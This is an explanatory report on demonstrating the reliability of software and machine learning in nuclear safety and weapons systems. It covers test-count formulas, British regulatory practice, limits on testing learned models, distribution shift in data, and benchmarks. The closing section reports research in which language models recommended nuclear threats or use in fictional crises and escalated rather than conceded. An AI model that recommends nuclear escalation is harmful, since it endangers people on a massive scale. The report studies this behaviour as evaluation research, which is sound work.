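For p = 1 in 10,000 and C = 95%, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3.0, and the denominator is ln(0.9999), or about −0.0001. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 30,000 tests, all without a failure. The table gives the exact numbers for other claims.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 95% | Tests for 99% |
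|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. Testing is quite practical for modest claims. When engineers replaced software in the data processing and control system at Dungeness B, a British nuclear plant, they ran 395 tests without a failure, five more than the formula requires to support a claim of better than 1 in 100 at 98% confidence.

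The 99% confidence figure means that a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or worse would fail at least one of the 46,050 tests 99 times out of 100. The chance that this particular system is good enough may not be 99%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before anyone tested it.

British practice uses more than one column of the table. In its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the regulator ONR asks for 95 to 99% confidence in a safety case but accepts 50%, a "best estimate", in the models that add up a whole plant's risk. Researchers working for ONR found that modellers lack guidance on producing best estimates for software, and that software failures can artificially dominate the results.

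If the system fails a test, ONR expects engineers to correct the fault and retest the revised version. The corrected system is a new one, so its run of successes starts from zero. Statistically, engineers could accept one failure and still reach 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with about 66,000 tests, but they would be unlikely to leave a known fault in a shutdown system.

### The conditions behind the formula

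The arithmetic holds only under certain conditions. Kuball (2024), in a presentation for the power company EDF, explained that testers must draw the tests at random from the device's operational profile, a model of how operators will use it. No test may influence the result of another, and the testers must detect every failure. ONR adds that the system must start each test in the same state and in the configuration that the plant will use. The method applies only to systems that act on demand, not to those that run continuously.

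Detecting every failure requires an "oracle", a way to judge whether the system did the right thing. Checking 46,000 simulated emergencies by hand is impractical, so the oracle is usually another program, and ONR warns that building one can be difficult. If the oracle misses half of all failures, 30,000 tests with no detected failures support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

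Running the tests may be the quickest part. At one minute each, 46,000 tests take about 32 days. Much of the effort goes into writing the operational profile and building the equipment to run the tests. The University of Bristol says its researchers developed statistical testing into key evidence for licensing new nuclear software in Britain. That is the university's own account, but ONR now highly recommends the technique.

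Even so, ONR does not let a licensee rely on statistical testing alone. The licensee must show that the supplier developed the software to a high standard, and a separate team must examine the finished product. This includes static analysis, in which the team checks the source code for inconsistencies and dangerous constructions without running it. Testing adds numerical support to an argument that rests mainly on knowing how the software works and how the supplier wrote it.

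### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives the required running time without a failure, which is −ln(1 − C) divided by the failure rate. To show a rate of one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence, engineers would need to run the system for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). This isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

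In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

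One shortcut is to find and fix bugs, plot how fast the program improves, and extrapolate to the reliability it will eventually reach. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. Extrapolating the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take some 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each remaining fault is harder to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In their example, testing a military-style command and control program for nearly twelve times as long improved its average time between failures less than fourfold.

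Littlewood and Strigini's analysis suggests that a good development record cannot replace the missing tests. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nobody had any reason beforehand to expect success or failure, the chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next system falls short. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but on their analysis the improvement is far too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

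Littlewood and Strigini argue that very high software reliability can't be demonstrated in advance, not that it can't be achieved. They mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But the telephone companies learned how reliable the exchanges were by running many of them for years, whereas a nuclear regulator has to decide before the reactor starts.

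Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. Testing can demonstrate an extremely low failure rate for these systems in a reasonable time. A reactor protection system fits the exception fairly well. If it has to act once a year and fails once in 10,000 demands, it fails roughly once in 90 million hours, well within the range Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. A month of one-minute tests could support that figure, because each test stands in for a year of operation. Engineers couldn't shorten testing this way for an AI system that adjusts a reactor's power several times a second.

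### Sizewell B

Britain faced these limits at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor whose designers wanted a computer to shut it down if a fault occurred. The government told Parliament in a written answer that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a second system without computers would protect against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

Some invented figures show why the work is split this way. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the software fails once in 10,000 demands, an unprotected fault should occur once in 100 million years. The fault is so rare that a limited claim about the software's reliability is enough. With the same software, a fault that occurs every year would go unprotected once in 10,000 years. That is often enough to require a second system, which can't use the same software because one bug could disable both.

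A minister confirmed to Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the primary system's software to operate until Nuclear Electric, the plant's operator, had produced an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectorate also published its requirements for the software.

Westinghouse supplied the software for Sizewell B's primary protection system, and Nuclear Electric reviewed and analysed it extensively. The analysis in Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, was retrospective, meaning that the analysts examined code others had already written. They used MALPAS, a set of tools that translates a program into an intermediate language and checks different aspects of its correctness. Engineers later chose MALPAS for Hinkley Point C. *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, in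 Modern Power Systems, describes that work as the largest formal proof yet attempted with the tools.

A study group that advised the British nuclear authorities supported using computers and thought they could make plants safer (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*). But it found that demonstrating their dependability at the time of licensing had often been difficult and expensive. It called the reliability that anyone can demonstrate for software "quite modest" and said safety cases should not depend on a higher figure. It also wanted the organisations involved at Sizewell B to record their experience while people still remembered it.

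ONR cites the group's report, among others, for the limit it applies today. It considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best claim that can be justified for any single computer-based safety system, although it allows that better techniques may change this. A licensee needs the full programme of analysis and testing to make that claim. Without a robust justification, ONR limits the claim to about three failures in ten demands.

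### What a learned component changes

The formula does not depend on how the system works internally, so in principle it works as well for a neural network as for a written rule about pressure. Yet the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure, and that for most AI systems testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance of safety.

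Part of the explanation is that the formula's conditions are harder to meet with a learned component. The tested system has to stay the same, but AI systems may need frequent retraining. Programmers who correct one line of conventional software can trace which other parts use it, whereas retraining can change every number in a network, including those that produced correct answers. The regulators warn that retraining can also introduce new biases or make the model fit its latest data too closely. Even if the plant doesn't retrain the model, the conditions around it may change until the original data no longer represent them.

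The oracle, which decides whether each test was passed, is also harder to build for a model that learns from data. A shutdown system must act within a set time once pressure passes a set value, and another program can check whether it did. But an engineer who asks a language model why a pump is vibrating may get an answer that is partly right, or right for the wrong reason. Adelard, the consultancy that wrote the route map for ONR, notes that failure is harder to define for models that learn from data because developers may build only high-level requirements directly into them.

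Reliability testing is limited by how well the tests represent real conditions. Suppose 1 demand in 1,000 comes from a situation missing from the tests, and the model fails on half of those demands. Its true failure probability is then at least 1 in 2,000, even if it has passed all of a million tests.

ONR doesn't accept testing alone for ordinary software either, but there the reviewers can also read the code. Static analysis of a neural network's code reveals almost nothing about what the network will do, so a licensee who wants to use a learned component lacks much of the evidence that normally accompanies the tests.

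The statement that no method exists is slightly too strong, because anyone can calculate an upper limit on the failure probability of an unchanging model over a defined set of cases. But nobody has a general way to show that the limit still applies in a working plant, and a regulator needs that evidence before it can credit the component with any particular reliability.

In March 2026 Adelard judged that AI standards were not yet mature enough to provide a solid foundation for assessing these systems. Until they are, suppliers have to start from existing software standards. In the United States, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) found in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a plant using AI would have to meet the requirements for its digital instrumentation and control systems. A supplier may therefore have to satisfy standards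 written on the assumption that someone could read the program.

### Testing a frozen model

Some of these difficulties disappear if the supplier freezes the model, which meets the condition that the system stay the same. A frozen model may also be easier to test than conventional software in some ways. A network that classifies one image at a time, with no memory of earlier images, starts every test in an identical state. It may also process thousands of cases in a few minutes. Language models are harder to test because developers often run them with some randomness, so they can give different answers to the same question.

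The main obstacle to a strong claim of reliability is that learned components make mistakes. A classifier that is 99% accurate fails on 1 case in 100, so it would make about 460 errors in 46,000 tests. More tests would measure that error rate more precisely, but they could not support a claim that it fails only 1 time in 10,000.

Developers often train many versions of a model and submit the best one, which can also make test results misleading. Suppose a company trains 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, and gives each a separate set of 30,000 tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all its tests, but there is a 64% chance that at least one version will. If the company then presents the winner's results as though it had tested only that version, the claim of 95% confidence is false. Developers can avoid this by choosing the model first and then testing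 it on cases they have never seen, preferably with someone else running the tests.

Within these limits, the approach seems sound for modest claims. If a system passes 29 representative tests without a failure, that supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails on no more than 1 in 10 demands. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100 takes 299 tests. For conventional systems, ONR associates claims in that range with its lowest safety class. A frozen model that recognises a few well-understood faults in a pump could plausibly meet such a claim, given good test data and some further evidence about how the developers built it. Shutting down a reactor requires much higher reliability, but the pump example makes a blanket refusal to quantify AI reliability hard to defend.

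### Bayesian arguments

A Bayesian argument starts from what someone already believes about a system and revises that belief using the test results. It can therefore include evidence that the simple formula leaves out, such as the quality of the design or the record of similar products. People who use this approach hope that good prior evidence will reduce the number of tests needed.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach to the classical one but show that it achieves little alone. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving for a further time t. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million must have more or less believed that before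 the test began.

Later work makes the beliefs more explicit. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that some uncertainty is inevitable and that experts should state how confident they are in each claim. Even a small doubt can largely determine the overall chance of failure. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but the remaining 1% could mean that it always fails, the chance of failure on any given demand could be about 1 in 100.

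Testing reduces that doubt most effectively when the expert has reason to think that the software may contain no faults at all. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of this and the program passes 1,000 tests. Even on the most pessimistic assumption about how often the program would fail if it had a fault, the chance of failure on the next demand is only about 1 in 25,000. If the engineer had been just 10% sure, the chance after the same tests would be about 1 in 900, which is close to the figure for someone who started with no opinion. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* explores this kind of reasoning, including ways to make it less conservative.

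Bayesian methods are much more useful for assessing a simple written program than a neural network, because an expert who has read a short program and checked a proof of it might reasonably believe that it is perfect. Few experts could believe that about a network with known errors on its test data. They could still use a weaker belief, for example that a new version is probably no worse than one with ten years of good service. But someone has to justify that belief, and it is unclear how similar a retrained network is to the earlier version. For networks, Bayesian methods are valuable mainly because they force people to state such assumptions where a regulator can challenge them.

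### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification avoids sampling. An analyst states a property, such as "for every pressure in this range, the output stays below this value", and proves mathematically that it holds for every input in the range, including those nobody would have thought to test.

For example, a tiny network might take two readings, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One internal unit calculates x − y, the other calculates y − x, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two. A simple verification program calculates the range of each unit separately, gets 0 to 1 for both, and so proves only that the output can't exceed 2. That limit is correct, but higher than the true maximum of 1, because the two units can't both be positive. To prove the lower limit, the program has to consider separately the cases in which each unit is positive or zero.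 Two units give at most four combinations, but the possible number doubles with every unit added, and 100 units could give more than a million trillion trillion. Good tools can rule out many combinations without examining them, but large networks remain much harder to verify than small ones.

A harder problem is deciding what to prove. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Engineers can write a description of a pressure rule that captures nearly everything they want. For a network that detects a failing bearing from its vibration, they would need a formula for how a failing bearing vibrates, and if they had one, they probably wouldn't need the network. They can prove that a small disturbance in the signal won't change the network's output, but this doesn't show that the output is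 correct.

Formal verification looks most promising for small networks whose task has a precise physical definition, such as a network that reproduces a slow engineering calculation more quickly. It can also prove that a controller never commands too large a movement, although a simple limiter on the output could enforce the same thing. It cannot currently prove that a language model gives good advice in a control room, because "good advice" has no formal definition.

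### Weapons systems

The same arithmetic applies to nuclear weapons systems, though their certifiers publish little about reliability targets. Butler and Finelli listed the arming of nuclear warheads among the uses of software that concerned them. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication that protects against an enemy conflicts with simple, conservative design. They were discussing military systems in general, not nuclear weapons specifically, which have an "always/never" standard.

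A missile-warning classifier can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and the two error rates are hard to measure for different reasons. A missed attack is a failure on demand, but no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so every test has to use a simulation or a substitute such as a test launch. A false alarm is a failure in continuous operation. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once a century, operators would need about 300 years without one. They could replay old sensor recordings at high speed, but running the same ten years of data thirty times would not provide 300 years of independent evidence.

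## Data and simulated scenarios as certification evidence

A test can only reveal problems that its data cover, however often engineers repeat it. Developers train a learned component on data, then use more data to show a reviewer that it behaves well enough. If both sets of data share a flaw, the component will learn the flaw and still pass the test.

### What makes data count as evidence

Before data can support a safety case, a reviewer needs to know where they came from, whether their labels are correct and whether they cover the conditions in which the plant will use the component. Developers must also keep the test data separate from the training data. Research on critical heat flux shows that this takes a lot of work, even with laboratory measurements.

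In many reactors, water carries heat away from the fuel rods partly by boiling on their surface. If a rod gives off heat faster than a limit called the critical heat flux, which depends on the conditions around it, the boiling stops cooling it properly. The rod's temperature then rises sharply, its outer wall corrodes faster and it may fail. Engineers predict the limit with formulas and lookup tables fitted to experiments. In 2019 the NRC released the data behind one widely used table, 24,579 measurements from 59 sources, collected over 60 years. All the measurements came from experiments with water flowing up evenly heated tubes.

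Some of these measurements are hard to trace. *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) discarded 258 entries with doubtful inlet conditions because it was unclear how the original experimenters had arrived at the figures. Instruments also changed over the decades. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) deals with this by drawing training and test data from every source in proportion. That balances the two sets, but it means the model is never tested on data from a new source, which is what a power plant would be.

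Labels are the answers a reviewer uses to mark the model. In this research they are measured values, though even those can be missing. Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025) could not determine the heat flux at the point of failure for 53 of the 888 experiments with uneven heating in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*, and left those values blank. Labels for a fault detector are usually less certain, since "healthy pump" may only mean that nobody noticed anything wrong. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to make 2% errors. A test with such labels can't support a claim of one failure in 10,000, however many cases it includes.

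Test data is hard to keep separate from training data because researchers reuse one another's experiments. Bourisaw and colleagues compiled 651 measurements from evenly heated tubes and found that 187 of them definitely or possibly overlapped with the NRC's database. Suppose a model trained on that database has memorised those 187 and is wrong on 10% of new cases. Tested on all 651, it would appear to be wrong on only 7%. The team therefore published a reduced set of 464 cases, and advises developers to keep closely matching records together when they divide the data.

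### A model moved to a different weld

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Suppose a company trains a network to find cracks in welds using ultrasound, which reflects off gaps in metal. The company trains it only on carbon steel welds, and it finds 95% of the cracks in a separate set of carbon steel welds. A nuclear plant then uses it on stainless steel welds, whose coarser grains scatter the sound and create extra echoes. The network may report cracks that aren't there, or it may mistake the echo from a real crack for scatter. The 95% detection rate still holds for carbon steel, but it can't be used to predict how the network performs on stainless steel.

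Plant staff might not find out for years, because a missed crack produces no alarm and the weld goes into the records as sound. If the company later retrains the network on those records, it will teach the network that the crack was normal.

Distribution shift can also begin in the laboratory. Real cracks are rare, so a developer may cut artificial ones into sample welds. These notches have smoother sides than cracks that grew in service, so the network could become very good at finding notches but less good at finding real cracks. This problem will matter more as automated inspection spreads. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has been evaluating software that analyses inspections at nuclear plants, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

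As a precaution, developers can program a system to check each new case against the range of its training data and refuse to answer outside that range. This works only for properties that were recorded. If the developers recorded the thickness of each weld but not its grain, a stainless steel weld of ordinary thickness would pass the check even if its grain was unlike any in the training data.

### The critical heat flux benchmark

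The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), through which OECD countries cooperate on nuclear technology, has run an international test of how well machine learning performs inside and outside its training range. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre and Delipei, 2024) set out the tasks seven months before entries were due. Participants trained their models on the NRC's database, then predicted the results of 560 experiments, which the organisers had withheld. About 250 of these experiments lay outside the range of the training data. Some used tubes up to 37.5 mm wide, more than twice the width of any in the database.

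*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, September 2025), presented at an NRC workshop, gives preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. Thirty were neural networks and 17 were tree-based models, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits in the data.

| Test data | Measurements | Error of the best models, compared with the lookup table |
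|---|---|---|
| Public database | 24,579 | A third to a fifth |
| Withheld, inside the training range | About 310 | A half to a third |
| Withheld, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | About half |
| Withheld, flow above 8,000 kg per square metre per second | 34 | No comparison possible |

The first row is the least informative because the models had trained on data from that set. The second is good evidence that machine learning can beat an established engineering method under familiar conditions. However, these results are for the best models, and a plant operator would need to know beforehand which model would perform best.

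Accuracy fell significantly outside the training range, as the organisers had expected. Tree-based models seemed to hold up better, but this may not be because they had captured more of the physics. A tree can't continue a trend, so beyond its data it roughly repeats the value at the edge. The resulting error may be small just past the edge but large further out.

The organisers also asked for predictions in which one input varied while the others stayed fixed. Most models showed no obvious sign of having memorised their data. But where measurements were missing, the models' predictions differed widely from one another, even inside the overall range of the database. This is a problem for any rule that accepts a model's predictions within the range of its training data. The organisers counted a case as within range if it fell inside the smallest convex envelope around the training data in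 all five input variables, and such an envelope can contain large regions without data.

Average error is also a poor measure of safety. Furlong and colleagues report the share of large errors as well. On tube data, their best type of model was wrong by more than 25% in about 6% of cases, compared with 22% for the lookup table. That is a large improvement, but their measure doesn't separate underestimates, which make a plant give up some power, from overestimates, which could let it run the fuel too hot.

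### From tubes to fuel

Reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods, with water mixing between them and grids holding them in place. Furlong and colleagues applied models trained only on separate tubes to square-bundle experiments from a database that the research institute EPRI published in 1982. The models generally transferred well and beat traditional methods across most shapes and operating conditions.

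This is evidence against assuming that a learned model will fail whenever its surroundings change. In a smaller experiment, however, Bourisaw and colleagues trained a network on evenly heated tubes, and its accuracy dropped significantly on unevenly heated ones. They used an early version of their data and have not repeated the calculation with the corrected version. The lookup table's typical error also rose, from about 20% to 36%, so distribution shift is not a problem only for learned models.

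The difference may come from how much each team left to the network to calculate. Furlong and colleagues put their models inside an established program that calculates the flow and mixing in a bundle from physical equations, so the models only had to evaluate local conditions, many of which resembled those in a tube. Bourisaw and colleagues gave their network no description of how the heating varied along the tube.

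The most accurate type of model on tubes took the length of the heated section as an input, but the best overall on bundles was a version without it. Le Corre and colleagues had warned that heated length correlates with critical heat flux in the database without causing it. A developer who chose a model only by its test score on tubes would have picked the wrong one for the reactor.

Nobody could have learned any of this from the tube data. The transfer could serve as evidence only because laboratories had already done expensive experiments on bundles. OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* schedules the benchmark's entries on ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes for September 2027, with fuel bundles to follow.

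### When the dangerous cases have never happened

Engineers can heat a test bundle to its limit, but they can't cause meltdowns in real plants to test an AI adviser. The historical record contains almost no serious accidents, so developers use simulators, which can simulate the same pipe break ten thousand times overnight. Success in a simulator supports a claim about a real plant only if several conditions hold.

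Before simulated results can count as evidence, someone must compare the simulator with reality in conditions close to the ones that matter. Suppose the simulator calculates that operators have 30 seconds to respond after a pipe breaks, but in the real plant they would have 20. A network trained and tested on the simulator's output could score perfectly and still respond ten seconds too late. More simulated tests would not expose the error, because each one would repeat it.

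The network must also rely on features that exist in the real plant's data. Simulated sensor readings may contain less electrical noise than real ones, so a network trained on real recordings of normal operation and simulated accidents can learn to recognise an accident by the lack of noise. It would then pass every simulated test but miss a real accident. The scenarios must also cover the accidents that could happen, but they can include only those that somebody has imagined. If the results are used to estimate a failure rate, the scenarios must occur in roughly the proportions that the plant will face.

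Conventional safety analysis also depends on simulation, so regulators would be inconsistent if they refused all simulated evidence for AI. But a physics program contains equations, such as the conservation of energy, that give a reviewer some reason to trust it in conditions between those tested by experiment. A neural network trained on the program's output provides no such reason, so the reviewer has to establish both that the network reproduces the program's results and that the program accurately represents the plant.

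### RegLab and the limits of explanation

The NEA's International RegLab project brings regulators, plant operators and technology companies together to examine a proposed use of AI before anyone applies for approval. Its first cycle considered software that monitors plant data in real time and flags anomalies. The participants wrote a mock case covering safety, security and environmental protection, then examined it in two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* reports that about 30 of them met in Toronto in October 2025.

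They thought such software could detect problems earlier and improve safety margins. They also concluded that explainability, the ability to show why the software reached its answer, is essential but not enough where the consequences for safety are high. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that they wanted quantifiable, auditable justifications.

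Explaining the software's alarms does not show how often it misses a failure, because a missed failure produces no alarm to explain. Suppose the software flags a coolant pump and shows that a rising bearing temperature triggered the alarm. An engineer can check the thermometer and agree with the alarm, but only tests on data that include enough failing bearings can show how often the software misses them.

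This is probably why the participants emphasized data assurance. They asked for data that was representative and well managed, not just plentiful. A plant that has recorded its pumps every second for 20 years may have billions of readings but only three examples of a bearing failure. The participants suggested independent checks on the data, records that let an auditor trace it, and tight boundaries to stop the software from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. They also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits, and insisted on several different safety barriers for that use.

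Regulatory or technical bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States support the project. The case was hypothetical, so its conclusions are expert opinion, not test results. They still carry some weight because vendors and operators, who would benefit from easier approval, helped reach them. The participants recommended that working groups write guidance on testing AI, limits on its use and common ways to describe data. Until that guidance exists, applicants can know that their data must be representative, but not how representative it must be.

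### The US regulator's tabletop study

The NRC has tried out a review in more detail, in an exercise where Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application and Sandia National Laboratories designed a way to evaluate it (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*). The application concerned a system at an Argonne test facility that purifies liquid sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactors.

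Argonne's software is calibrated on past data and uses physical equations to calculate what each sensor should read. When the real readings differ, it uses the difference to rank the possible faults, including faulty sensors, by probability. This is a favourable case for AI because people can inspect much of the reasoning.

The evaluation had two steps. In the first, reviewers decided whether the application was ready for review by rating it on a four-level scale for each of performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For transparency, the lowest level meant that the system was a black box, and the highest meant that it gave users an accurate mental model of how it worked. In the second step, the safety evaluation, the reviewers sent back questions.

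Many of their questions were about data, including how Argonne had divided its data for training, tuning and testing, and how accuracy varied with each input. Others were about choices that people must make however much data they have, such as how to set the threshold for reporting a fault and the prior probability of each fault, meaning how likely it is before any symptoms appear.

The prior can change the result a great deal. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of blockages and 1% of the time when nothing is blocked. If the software's prior is that blockages are present 1% of the time, the symptom raises the probability of a blockage to 48%. With a prior of 0.1%, the symptom raises it to only 8%. Two blockages in a plant's lifetime are too few to show with much confidence which prior is right.

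Reviewers also asked how staff would decide when to recalibrate the software, which would alter an approved system, and how its output would fit into maintenance procedures. Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should consider these questions during research and that safety reviewers should pay close attention to them. They left a harder problem for future work, which was to determine how accurate an AI system must be based on its effect on plant safety. Until that is done, a reviewer can't tell whether 97% accuracy is enough to approve a model.

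### How test launches become planning figures

The US military has faced a version of this problem for decades, since it plans for a nuclear war it can't rehearse in full. US Strategic Command's instruction SI 526-01, issued in June 2020, governs how test results become reliability figures. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a partly redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director published a critical study, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026).

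The military services choose weapons for testing so that, over the long term, the tested weapons are a true random sample of the deployed force. Where feasible, each test flight begins with an exercise version of the message that would order an attack. The results give two main figures. Weapon system reliability is the probability that a warhead detonates at or over its aim point, leaving aside enemy action. Accuracy is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land.

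Planners put these figures into a longer calculation:

Probability of arrival = survival before launch × weapon system reliability × chance of penetrating defences × (1 − chance of striking terrain on the way)

They multiply the probability that a weapon arrives by the probability that an arriving weapon does the intended damage to get "damage expectancy". With invented values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.01, the probability of arrival is about 0.80. If the probability of damage is 0.90, damage expectancy is about 0.72.

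Early in a weapon's life, the military services test it to estimate its reliability within a range. Later, they test it to detect whether reliability has fallen since the previous year, which is harder with few launches. Suppose reliability has fallen from 90% to 80% and a service flies four tests. All four would succeed 41% of the time after the decline and 66% of the time without it, so four successes would be weak evidence that reliability had held. Strategic Command has redacted how many tests it requires and how large a decline they must be able to detect.

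In some respects the instruction sets a good standard for evidence, one that many civil applicants for AI approval would struggle to meet. The services must keep a database detailed enough for a reader to reproduce the published figures, with reasons for every failure and every test they excluded. They must also give the source of any data they add from laboratory work or exercises.

The evidence is weakest for command and control. The services also estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step in time, but Strategic Command does not include this in weapon system reliability. In Hayes's example, a weapon reliability of 0.90 and a 0.85 chance that the crew receives and acts on the order give a combined probability of about 0.77. Each service chooses its own calculation method, subject to approval, so the figures may not be comparable.

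Hayes's deeper objection is that peacetime tests are a poor guide to wartime performance, because attacks in a war would be destroying satellites, aircraft and ground stations. This is a very large distribution shift, and random sampling doesn't correct for it. Sampling makes the tested missiles representative of the deployed missiles, but the tests still take place in peacetime conditions. Hayes also argues that the figures may give commanders false confidence and so make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The document can't establish this, because it contains no evidence of how presidents treat such figures.

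The 2020 instruction has no measures for AI, though Strategic Command may have revised it since. Hayes proposes adding measures of detection accuracy, false alarm rates and resistance to inputs an enemy has designed to deceive the system. All of these would be useful, but the same lack of wartime data would make them hard to measure.

### Ageing warheads and the missing war

Test missiles carry instruments in place of a live nuclear warhead. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, so its weapons laboratories assess ageing warheads by taking some apart, running experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and comparing simulations with records of past tests.

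Machine learning suits part of this work. A network trained on the results of a slow simulation can reproduce them quickly, which lets scientists examine many more ways a material might change with age. They can check very thoroughly that the network agrees with the simulation, but it is much harder to check that the simulation agrees with a 40-year-old warhead, because most of the warheads in the old tests were new. A 99% confidence figure from the network applies only to what the simulation would produce. This use seems defensible if experts treat the network as a faster way to explore possible changes, but much less so if its output replaces the dismantling and the experiments.

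Military technology analyst Paul Scharre has asked where the training data for nuclear war would come from. His question is hardest to answer for software that would interpret an enemy's intentions or recommend a response. A missile detector can train on sensor recordings of real test launches and satellite launches, but no comparable data exists for a leader's decisions during a nuclear exchange. The only wartime nuclear attacks were those on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons.

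### Language models in invented crises

Researchers have partly filled this gap by asking language models what a government should do in fictional crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, is the largest such study so far. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure.

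The researchers put each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers choosing a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

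The models often failed to agree with themselves.

| Model | Escalation prompts with five identical answers | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
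| All models | 43% | 24% |

Some of this variation comes from settings that control how random the models' answers are. An operator could reduce the randomness, which would make the answers more consistent but no more likely to be right.

The share of nuclear answers also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues are right not to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account. Adding a sentence about a threat to the state's survival and another that raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

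Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models play the leaders of opposing states through whole crises. In Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models' behavior fit several classic theories of strategy, but the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never made a concession or withdrew. These results look more alarming than the benchmark's, but the two aren't directly comparable because one question with five options tests something very different from a long contest with an opponent. Earlier work also found that changing the wording or the language could change the result. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

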